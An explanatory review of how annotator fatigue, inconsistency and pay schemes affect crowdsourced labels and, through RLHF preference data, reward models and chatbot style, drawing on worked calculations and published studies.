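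Tiredness could make the annotator's perception less reliable. If the standard deviation doubles, the chance of a "toxic" label falls from 0.62 to 0.56. Tiredness could instead make the annotator require stronger evidence before marking a post "toxic". If the threshold rises by 0.5, the post is 0.2 below it, and the chance is 0.42. A tired annotator might also skip reading one post in five and mark those "not toxic" by default, which makes the chance 0.8 × 0.62, or about 0.49.

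The requester then takes a majority vote among annotators who judge independently and are all in the same condition:

| Condition of the annotators | One annotator says "toxic" | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Perception twice as variable | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Threshold higher by 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| One post in five unread and marked "not toxic" | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

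If tiredness makes annotators' perception noisier, extra votes can make up for it. It takes about 101 tired annotators to do as well as 25 rested ones, so the requester pays for four times as many labels. Extra votes make the result worse, however, if tiredness raises the annotators' threshold. A single tired annotator still gets the post right 42 percent of the time, but a majority of 101 almost never does, because adding votes makes the result follow the raised threshold more consistently.

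With enough votes, the borderline posts, whose severity lies between the old threshold and the new one, all get the wrong label. A post 2 points above the old threshold should still get the right label, because even a tired annotator has a 0.93 chance of marking it toxic.

Lapses in attention can cause errors in either direction. If annotators tossed a coin for the posts they didn't read, the majority vote of 25 annotators would still be right 83 percent of the time. Lapses bias the label when annotators fall back on the same default answer, because their errors then go in one direction.

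Noise also does harm when a requester buys only one label per post. Among 1,000 harmless posts that are each 1.5 below the threshold, a rested annotator wrongly marks about 67 as toxic, while one whose perception is twice as variable wrongly marks about 227. When toxic posts are rare, random misperception alone can therefore make a forum look much more toxic than it is.

A requester could not tell from agreement between annotators whether tiredness had made their perception more variable or raised their threshold. Two rested annotators give the borderline post the same label 53 percent of the time, and the figure is about 51 percent with either change.

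In practice some annotators will be rested. If 15 of the 25 are rested and the other ten have a threshold 0.5 higher, the majority is right about two times in three, compared with nearly nine in ten for a fully rested group. A classifier trained on the tired group's labels would learn the higher threshold and let borderline abuse through. If the same annotators also labelled the test posts, the classifier would score well because the test would contain the same mistakes.

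### From preference labels to a reward model

The same errors in preference labels can affect a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these labels, then use it to train the chatbot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, culture, expertise and interface design among the things that make people's preferences vary.

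The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between the two rewards matters:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give a chance of one half. Turned around, the formula gives the difference in reward that fits an observed share p of choices for A:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose answer A is plain and correct, while answer B reads better but contains an error that takes five minutes to find. Rested annotators check often enough to prefer A 60 percent of the time. Tired ones tend to skip the check and prefer A only 40 percent of the time.

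If all the labels come from rested annotators, the learned difference is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41 in favour of A. If 30 percent come from tired annotators, A wins 0.7 × 60 plus 0.3 × 40, or 54 percent of comparisons, and the difference shrinks to 0.16. If 60 percent come from tired annotators, A wins only 48 percent and the difference is −0.08, so the reward model gives the answer with the error a higher score. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same mix of people would not change these figures.

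If tired annotators guess at random instead, they weaken the preference for A but can't reverse it on average, however many of them guess. When 30 percent of labels are random guesses, A wins 57 percent of the time and the difference is 0.28. When 60 percent are guesses, the difference falls to 0.16.

The final stage of training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often the chatbot gives each answer. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high scores and penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the ideal result, in which training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by e^(d/β), where d is the reward difference and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2 and the starting model produces both answers equally often, the trained model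 produces A 7.6 times as often as B when all the annotators are rested, 2.2 times as often when 30 percent of the labels come from tired annotators, and 0.67 times as often when 60 percent do.

These calculations assume a perfect fit to one pair of answers. A real reward model learns from many pairs at once, so accurate labels elsewhere may correct some of the error. They may not if the same habit, such as preferring fluent answers when checking them would take too long, affects thousands of pairs. The 40 percent figure is also invented. Nobody has established whether tired annotators choose the correct answer less often, or by how much.

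### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this mathematics to argue that annotators' condition could shape a chatbot's character. They focus mainly on sustained strain and distress, of which tiredness may be a part. A "rater state shift" is a lasting, systematic change in an annotator's attention, mood or self-control caused by working conditions. It becomes a "confound" when it alters the recorded preference. Earlier research on annotator bias mostly compared people with different backgrounds or beliefs, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask whether the same person judges differently under different conditions.

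Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways in which strain could affect preference labels. An annotator might label abusive text in the morning and still be affected by it while ranking answers in the afternoon. Or the requests being answered might themselves be distressing, for example when users talk about suicide. They acknowledge that there is little public evidence about strain in people who rank answers.

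Suppose strain affects 20 percent of labels and, in those cases, raises the chance that an annotator chooses a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall share of that kind of answer then rises by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 percent. This happens even if annotators never influence one another, as long as strain pushes them the same way, because shifts in random directions would cancel out.

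Annotators who work for one vendor, on the same shifts and with the same material, may also make similar judgements, so their labels provide less independent information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assume a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200 annotators, in which case 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as about 48 independent people. The figure of 0.1 is an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. Such a correlation doesn't enlarge the 3-point shift but makes it much harder to detect, because the standard error of a preference near 50 percent is 1.6 points with 1,000 independent people and about 7 points with 48.

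The hypothesis also names a direction. Annotators under strain, it holds, come to prefer answers that acknowledge emotion at once, validate the user without conditions, mirror the user's feelings and delay any practical advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this style "survival level emotional authenticity" and derive five predictions:

1. The longer annotators have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
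2. In the resulting models, the style is strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness and weakest for factual questions.
3. Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional requests and least on neutral ones.
4. When users are in distress, affected models offer a lot of validation compared with redirection towards advice or help.
5. On borderline requests, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards emotional support and away from stock refusals.

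Only the first prediction concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires records that AI companies keep private. The other four concern what models write, which has many causes. A company may deliberately make its chatbot emotionally engaging, and would have good reason to make it warmest when a user is lonely. Voice features, system prompts and users' projections could also make a chatbot seem warm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list these alternatives and say that finding the predicted style in a model would not prove where it came from.

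Their planned pilot study would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3, to check whether the proposed measures of style work. Because OpenAI's GPT-4o, not people, rated the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu 3, the pilot could show whether a style passes from one model to another through preference labels, but not whether a tired or distressed person introduced it.

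Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis and say they have no direct evidence that such a change in annotators affected any model. They say that evidence against it would include preferences that stay stable over time after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes in the instructions. Their mathematics is sound under its assumptions, and they are right to warn that a reward model can pass its tests if the test labels come from the same strained annotators. Their claim that strain leads people to prefer validation is much more speculative, since exhausted annotators might just as easily lose patience with effusive answers.

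### Inconsistent ratings and the harm label

Evidence from real ratings shows that the choice of annotators can change the result. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two datasets used in RLHF research for people who had given different scores to the same or very similar material. In PRISM people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was, both on scales up to 100.

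Ratings by the same person differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues then split the PluriHarms annotators at the median inconsistency score. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. In this dataset, then, the inconsistent annotators' ratings did not just vary randomly around the same average as the others'.

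The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so if the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The changed labels come from simulated votes of five annotators per prompt, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". An appendix reports that the label changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some prompts were probably so close to the cut-off that almost any change of voters would have changed their labels.

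The inconsistency score is also questionable. It measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them may get a worse score than someone who rates them all as very harmful. That could explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

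Even real inconsistency may not come from fatigue. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no opinion about what they are rating, for example when it is a greeting, and that in other cases they form one on the spot. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical material, the researchers attributed 25 to a missing opinion, 14 to an opinion formed on the spot, and only four to problems with the rating process, such as careless reading.

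This classification relies heavily on the content and can't rule out tiredness. A tired annotator might well click anywhere on the scale for a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and it varied with the wording and the type of content. But attention checks catch people who have stopped reading and miss those who are reading a little less carefully than an hour earlier. Tiredness could also affect difficult prompts more than easy ones.

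The researchers also tried to predict who would be inconsistent in PluriHarms from age, education, politics, experience of online toxicity and other traits, with almost no success. The predictors did not include how long a person had been working or when they had last taken a break.

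## What studies of long labelling work have measured

Studies of long labelling work have reached conflicting results. The workers in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* described images on Mechanical Turk for up to nine months with almost no loss of accuracy, while the three students in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* agreed less and less over ten weeks. Other studies covered shorter stretches of work. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) tested whether a label depends on the one before it. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a label depends on the item's place in the list, and *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) had people label the same texts twice.

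| Study | Task | Annotators | Work per person | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Glimpse Far into the Future* | Describing parts of an image | 657 Mechanical Turk workers | Median of 23 hours, over up to nine months | Share of descriptions that other workers judged true | 97.9% at the start, 96.6% at the end |
| *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* | Sentiment of tweets in Setswana | Three students | About 3,500 tweets in ten weeks | Agreement (kappa) | 0.92 in the first batch, 0.60 in the seventh |
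| Mathur and colleagues | Scoring machine translations | Crowd workers, at least 15 per set | 100 sentences per set | Link between a score and the one before it | Weak, and weaker still by the end |
| Beck and colleagues | Marking tweets as hateful or offensive | 908 people from Prolific | 50 tweets | Share of tweets marked | 2.8 points fewer "hateful" labels on the last tweet than on the first |
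| Abercrombie and colleagues | Four text tasks | 16 people from Prolific | 200 items, twice | Same label two weeks later | 74.2% |

The only large decline comes from the smallest group.

### Steady accuracy on Mechanical Turk

Besides describing images, workers in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* wrote questions and answers about them and checked other workers' answers. The researchers compared the start and end of each person's work for everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks of one kind. Average accuracy went from 88.4 to 87.5 percent for writing questions, and from 88.1 to 89.0 percent for checking. Individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by only about three points on average, so the small overall changes were not the result of large gains and losses cancelling out.

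Workers got faster, and the average time per check fell from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds. Their writing also became more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs in consecutive tasks falling from 82 to 78 percent for descriptions and from 61 to 54 percent for questions. The accuracy score could not capture this repetition, since a repetitive description can still be accurate. Workers may therefore have saved some effort on parts of the work that nobody checked.

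Workers could rest easily because they had two and a half hours to finish a four-minute task and could stop for the day whenever they liked. The researchers also measured time as a percentage of each person's whole stay on the project, which mixes the start of one evening's work with the end of another's. Someone who got careless after two hours every evening and recovered overnight would therefore look steady. The result is good evidence against a decline over months, but not against a decline within a single day.

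The researchers suspected that workers did only as well as they had to, and tested this in an experiment with 1,134 people. Each task contained 58 image descriptions to mark as true or false, including three with known answers. The requester normally rejected a task if the worker's score on the last 30 descriptions with known answers was below a threshold. The threshold was 96 percent for some workers and 70 percent for others. Some workers in each group could see their score.

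Average accuracy was between 93 and 95 percent in all four groups, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The threshold mainly affected which workers stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the strict threshold and could see their score, 200 quit after falling below it. Some of them must have fallen below it through bad luck, because the strict rule allowed only one mistake in 30. Someone who gets 94 percent of such items right, the average in a pilot, would break that rule more than half the time.

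The known items were also too easy to reveal a slight loss of attention. One paired the caption "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress.

### Falling agreement on Setswana tweets

In the Setswana project, three undergraduates, all native speakers, sorted tweets into positive, negative, neutral, mixed and impossible to judge. They practised on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. The project measured agreement with a version of kappa that treats all labels as equally likely by chance. With five labels, a kappa of 0.92 means two students gave the same label about 94 percent of the time, and 0.60 means about 68 percent. More than half of the fall from 0.92 to 0.60 came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64).

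Harder tweets don't explain the fall in agreement. Agreement was about the same for long and short tweets, and for tweets that language-detection software had mistaken for another language. Faster labelling doesn't explain it either. The students went from about 20 seconds a tweet in training to under nine in the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was still high. They also didn't label the tweets they disagreed on any faster than the others.

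The main evidence for fatigue is that the students gave the same label to more tweets in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. But runs also get longer when an annotator uses one label more often. With the mix of labels in the finished dataset (about 42 percent neutral, 41 percent negative and 15 percent positive), tweets in random order would produce an average run of about 1.6. With 60 percent neutral, 30 percent negative and 10 percent positive, it would be about 1.9. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral, so a student who gradually changed how they separated the two could have produced both the longer runs and the lower agreement while paying full attention.

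The hours worked are also evidence against fatigue. At ten seconds a tweet, labelling 3,500 tweets takes just under ten hours, and the students spread this over ten weeks, with more and longer breaks in the later batches. If they were tired in May, the labelling was probably not the main cause.

The students' academic schedule fits the dates better. They did the fifth batch from 10 to 18 April, when the university's first quarter was ending and tests and deadlines were increasing. Two of them finished the seventh on 24 May, the day before a period in which the university discouraged non-academic activities. Students with exams coming may be distracted or tired from studying, and they may forget what they agreed in training. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one term at one university.

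The researchers themselves give most weight to how close together in time the three students labelled each tweet:

| Time between the first and last label on a tweet | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

In a small group of 120 tweets, agreement between annotators dropped sharply when they worked more than a minute apart, then stayed level for gaps of up to a day. One suggested explanation is that people who work at the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases in the same way. If that were the whole explanation, agreement should fall gradually as the gap grows.

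If the students labelled together at first, that would explain the sharp drop in agreement. At nine to 20 seconds a tweet, three people can label hundreds of tweets within a minute of one another only by going through the list together, probably in the same room or on a call. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still talk. A kappa of 0.98 is also very high for tweets that are often hard to class as negative or neutral. The timestamps can't show whether the students conferred, but if they did, agreement later fell partly because they went back to judging independently.

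This leaves the difference between 0.80 and 0.65 among tweets that the students labelled separately. Exams are the most likely cause, because the long gaps were concentrated in the later batches. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. This pattern also makes it hard to separate the effect of the gap from the effects of anything else that changed during the term. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would help, and the researchers have published the timestamps needed.

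They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together in live sessions. Live sessions would probably raise agreement, but the short window is safer because annotators who influence one another can agree on a wrong label.

### The influence of earlier items

Mathur and colleagues found that the previous label influenced the next one in two tasks with two possible answers. In the first task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. In the second, they decided which of two events came first. After allowing for the correct answer, the odds that workers gave a particular answer were about 16 percent lower in the first task and 43 percent lower in the second if they had just given the same answer. These figures are for workers who were right at least 60 percent of the time.

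Workers may have expected the answers to alternate more often than they would in a random order, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. They may also have compared each item with the one before it, so that a fairly clear case looked doubtful after a very clear one.

Scores for machine translations moved in the opposite direction, with a translation scoring 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good one than after a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the sentences in the same order and so shared the error. As in the threshold example, extra annotators don't remove a bias they share. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator removes it with almost no extra work, because the errors then fall on different items.

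The influence of the previous score also shrank as people worked. Among the most reliable workers, it was about three times as strong in the first third of the 100 sentences as in the last. Mathur and colleagues think this is because people were still learning to use the scale at the start. Among workers whose scores were bad enough for rejection, the influence was much stronger throughout and didn't shrink. Fatigue may make people rely more on their previous answer, but this effect did not appear within 100 sentences.

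### The labelling screen and the place in the list

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Annotation Sensitivity* that the layout of a form can change labels by several points. They randomly assigned 917 Americans from Prolific to one of five layouts. All five groups answered the same two questions about the same 3,000 tweets, with each person labelling up to 50.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hateful |
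|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offence first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate, then all again for offence | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offence, then all again for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The last two rows come close to testing the effect of long work. Annotators marked 54.4 percent of tweets offensive when they answered that question on the second pass, compared with 59.0 percent on the first. The share marked hateful was also lower on the second pass, at 31.8 percent compared with 33.5. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second pass. But by then annotators had already judged each tweet on the other question, and deciding that a tweet isn't hateful may make it seem less offensive too.

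The layout also had a modest effect on models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained separate versions of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of offensive and inoffensive tweets that a model gets right, was 77 percent for models trained on the one-screen labels and 79 to 80 percent for the others. This doesn't prove that the one-screen labels were worse, because there was no true answer to compare them with and four fifths of the test labels came from other layouts.

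Beck and colleagues used the same data to see whether labels changed from the first tweet to the fiftieth. The chance of a "hateful" label fell by 2.8 percentage points and that of an "offensive" label by 4.5. They suggest fatigue or boredom as a possible cause but say they can't test this with their data.

The trend is uncertain. The tweets were in random order, but all 15 people who labelled a given batch saw the same order. If milder tweets happened to fall near the end of several batches, all 15 sets of labels would show a decline. The published margins of error appear to treat the 44,550 labels as independent, although they cover only 3,000 tweets. If the share of people who call a tweet hateful varies between tweets with a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is plausible, the true margins are roughly two and a half times as wide. The fall in "hateful" labels could then be due to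 chance, and the fall in "offensive" labels would be borderline significant.

The effort a task requires can affect labels even without fatigue. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes an experiment in which people checked labels that an AI had supposedly suggested. Participants corrected fewer labels when they also had to supply the right value for each error they reported.

### One person, two answers

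A researcher needs to know how often rested people change their labels before attributing a changed label to tiredness. Abercrombie and colleagues had people judge whether texts were offensive, what sentiment they expressed, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word such as "it" referred to anything. Each task had 50 items, which the same people were to label again two weeks later. Of the 30 people who started, 16 finished both rounds.

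Annotators who labelled the same items twice gave the same label 74.2 percent of the time, ranging from 69 percent for sentiment to about 80 percent for the last task. Two different people agreed only slightly less often, 66.7 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary text would produce more consistent labels.

Annotators can repeat only about 74 percent of their earlier labels even if nothing about them has changed. Someone who chooses between two labels and gives their usual answer to an item 85 percent of the time will repeat their first label about 74.5 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Evidence of fatigue would have to show more changes than this ordinary inconsistency produces, or changes that mostly go in one direction.

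Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the gap between the two rounds grew. The gaps ranged from a few minutes to a few days in one study and from a week to a month in the other. After only a few minutes, people may just remember their earlier answers.

### Practice at the start

Annotators usually need some time to learn a task. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) used labels that 44 computer science students in Germany and Turkey gave to tweets about a 2016 American presidential debate. They write that the time per item typically drops quickly and then levels off, and cite crowdsourcing studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session.

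One study of students who labelled tweets excluded the later labels of those who had labelled the most, to avoid the effects of fatigue, so it can't show whether quality eventually fell. Practice can offset fatigue, so a study that compares only the start and end of a session may miss both effects.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from survivor bias, which can hide a drop in accuracy when tired workers leave early. Suppose 100 people start a two-hour job at 90 percent accuracy, and half of them would fall to 80 percent in the second hour. If 40 of those 50 feel tired and leave before then, the remaining 60 average 88.3 percent. The measured loss is 1.7 points, but it would have been five if everyone had stayed. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* is exposed to this bias because its main analysis covers only people who completed at least 100 tasks. That was 657 of 2,674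 workers for descriptions, 128 of 2,179 for questions and 177 of 3,913 for checks.

Acceptance rules also select steady workers. Everyone in that study already had an approval rating of at least 95 percent and risked losing it with careless work. Workers who doubted their work could quit, as most in the experiment did when they saw their score fall below the strict threshold. The Setswana project paid its students by the hour and needed all three to label every tweet, so a student who was losing interest couldn't just leave the work to someone else.

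This kind of selection helps requesters on open platforms, because tired people who leave don't add bad labels to the dataset. The long-term workers in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* wrote about 95 percent of the image descriptions, so those descriptions were steady in quality. But the same selection makes the study a poor guide to the last two hours of a shift at a vendor, where annotators can't leave early.

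The studies also cover very different lengths of work. Labelling fifty tweets may take well under half an hour, which is probably too short to cause much fatigue, while a project of several months includes many nights of sleep. None of the five studies in the first table measured a long shift with few breaks, which falls between the two. The studies also used different measures. Agreement can fall because one annotator out of three has started reading the guidelines differently, and it can stay high while all three make the same mistake.

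### A sound test for fatigue

A sound test for fatigue starts by showing each annotator the items in a different random order and repeating some of them. The repeats should be unmarked, far apart and hard to remember, or annotators may copy their first answer from memory.

Items with known answers show whether an annotator's accuracy has changed, which repeated items alone can't do. The known-answer items should include both harmful and harmless borderline cases, so that researchers can tell a stricter criterion from a reduced ability to distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

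Timestamps show how long someone has worked since the last break. That figure has to be separate from the number of items they have done in total, since practice builds up over weeks while fatigue goes away with rest. A statistical model can then estimate the two together:

log odds of "toxic" = severity of the item + leniency or strictness of the annotator + *a* × items done so far + *b* × minutes since the last break + *c* × previous label

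The log odds are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that the annotator marks the post toxic. The first two terms, the item and annotator effects, prevent a run of mild posts or the departure of strict annotators from looking like fatigue. Practice and lasting drift go into *a*, the influence of the previous item goes into *c*, and fatigue that pushes labels in one direction should appear in *b*. If *b* is −0.002, a post with a 50 percent chance of being marked toxic right after a break has a 44 percent chance two hours later. To test whether fatigue makes labels noisier, researchers can fit the same model to the known items, with "correct" in place of "toxic".

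No model can recover the labels that people who left early would have given if they had stayed. Researchers should therefore randomize the length of each session, pay annotators in full whatever the length, and report how many left early. They should also randomize break times, as break experiments do, because people who choose their own breaks tend to take them when they feel tired.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) carried out part of such a test in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. They studied the phrase "rather than", which has become much more common in research papers since researchers began using language models to help write them. Two of the researchers marked 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, each in a separate random order and without knowing which papers the uses came from. They worked in two batches on different days. In each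 batch, 40 of the early items reappeared later under new identifiers, which made 80 hidden repeats per annotator.

One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67. The first changed three items to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, so there was no sign of a shift in one direction. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. This annotator had also found 5.6 percent of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second. The rate rose from one day to another but not within either batch, which doesn't look like fatigue. The annotators had analysed the first batch before they labelled the second, and this may have made the phrase more irritating. Since old and new papers were mixed at random, such a change would affect both and have little effect on the comparison between them.

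Eighty repeats are enough to detect only large changes. For the first annotator, the margin of error on the net change is about ±6.5 percentage points, so a shift as large as the one Beck and colleagues reported could have gone unnoticed. If a fifth of labels change on repetition anyway, a study needs about 1,700 repeats, or 22 annotators with 80 repeats each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point fall.

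## Whether higher pay and breaks improve labels

Higher pay makes annotators do more work and sometimes better work. It improves accuracy mainly in tasks where taking more care helps, and the gains are often small. There is much less evidence on breaks, and it shows more about how long people keep working than about how well they label.

### When extra pay raises accuracy

Early experiments suggested that higher pay did not improve the quality of work. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that Mechanical Turk workers completed more tasks when each one paid more, but did not do them better. One explanation is that better-paid workers also came to think their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than workers who were paid less.

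Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article that contained 20 planted spelling mistakes. One group got an extra dollar unconditionally. Another group could earn the dollar by finding at least 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers in both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers on the basic rate. The conditional bonus cost less because only about half the workers earned it. Total pay averaged $0.97 per worker, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional bonus.

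The bonus helped only when it was large enough for workers to notice. Five cents had little or no effect, while each extra dollar led workers to find about 1.4 more mistakes. A bonus for finding every mistake that others had found made no clear difference, perhaps because workers thought they couldn't earn it.

Fear of rejection also made people work harder. Some workers on the basic rate learned that finding one mistake would guarantee their 50 cents, and they found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the guarantee. Ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk therefore already worked somewhat like a bonus, because workers assumed they might earn nothing for poor work.

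Extra pay also helped people who looked for small differences between pictures, but had little or no effect on people who transcribed handwriting or recordings of speakers with strong accents. Workers who took longer did better in the proofreading and picture tasks, but not in the transcription tasks. Workers on the basic rate already copied about 95 percent of the handwritten words correctly, which left little room for improvement. They got only about 75 percent of the spoken words right, but trying harder may not help someone who can't understand an accent.

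Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot at fixed pay before offering a bonus, to see whether workers who spend more time do better work. The pilot is cheap, but its results can be misleading because the workers who take longest may also be the most skilled.

Their results help explain why an earlier experiment, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, found little benefit from most of the payment schemes it compared. The bonuses for good work were only three cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. Workers did better when their pay depended on predicting their peers' answers, but such a scheme also gives annotators a reason to choose the label they expect from others even when they believe it is wrong.

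Some payment schemes are associated with worse work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), people drew boxes around objects in images. Their boxes scored 59.5 out of 100 for how well they matched the correct ones under a scheme with a bonus after the task, and 73.7 under the standard scheme.

### Bonuses compared with better instructions and tools

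Requesters can often improve labels more by changing the task than by changing the pay. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023), 307 people from Prolific looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and decided whether someone in a wheelchair could get in. Some could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Those offered the bonus averaged 80.1 percent accuracy, compared with 78.2 percent for the others, and took 27 percent longer per image.

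Clear rules helped much more. Annotators who had specific rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail, were right 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 74.9 percent for those who knew only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. The rules added about 0.4 seconds per image. But the researchers had used the same rules to decide which answers were correct, so the measured benefit is probably too large. An annotator without the rules might reasonably call a gentle ramp accessible even if it has no handrail.

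The bonus was expensive for what it achieved. If every annotator had an 80 percent chance of getting each image right, about 68 percent of them would earn the bonus, and the requester would pay about £2 per person for two more correct labels in every 100. The bonus could also leave annotators worse off, because someone who took 27 percent longer and missed it would earn about a fifth less per hour than someone who worked at the usual pace with no bonus on offer.

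Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a bonus on work closer to what AI companies now buy. People recruited through Prolific checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini, and the comparison used sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. The bonus doubled hourly pay for those who completed at least six ratings and got 80 percent right. Accuracy averaged 68.9 percent with the bonus on offer and 67.3 percent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People also worked more slowly when offered the bonus.

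The bonus may have helped with harder sentences. On sentences the AI fact-checker got wrong, annotators were 67.1 percent accurate with the bonus and 61.4 percent accurate without it. This difference was only just statistically significant and was one of several comparisons, so it needs to be replicated. Showing annotators search results and quoted evidence, without a bonus, raised their overall accuracy to 73.3 percent.

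### Bonuses for preference labels

A bonus for accuracy requires a right answer, which preference labels often lack. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using pairs of chatbot answers on which an existing reward model is most certain as check questions. In a test with 90 annotators from Prolific, people who got all the check questions right did better on the remaining pairs than people who missed at least one. The gap was smaller when the check was an obvious instruction, such as to select the first option.

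Hidden check questions therefore seem better at identifying careful annotators. But all 90 annotators could earn a bonus, so the test can't show whether the money made anyone more careful. Using a reward model to choose the questions also favours annotators whose labels match the model's, including any who make the same mistakes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, because expert checks work poorly when annotators have different preferences. But an annotator who always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, so a bonus based on consistency alone could encourage the kind of shortcut that biases a reward model.

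### Who takes the job, and who stays

Pay affects who does the work as well as how hard they try. Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, separated these effects in an experiment where 3,030 people from Prolific typed out sentences for five minutes. Most could choose between 3 cents per correct sentence and an hourly wage, which Herbst set at random between $1.20 and $21. Before they began typing, Herbst unexpectedly raised some of the lower wages to $21.

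The surprise raises had no clear effect on output, but the higher original hourly offers had drawn more productive typists away from the piece rate. People who had accepted $3 an hour or less typed an average of $4.62 worth of sentences an hour, at 3 cents a sentence. Those who had accepted at least $10.80 typed $6.56 worth, although both groups now earned $21 an hour.

Hourly pay itself reduced output by about 9 percent. Piece rates may not be better for a full day's work, because someone can type for five minutes at a speed they couldn't keep up for eight hours. Typing sentences also involves less judgement than labelling them, so the effect may differ in size for annotators.

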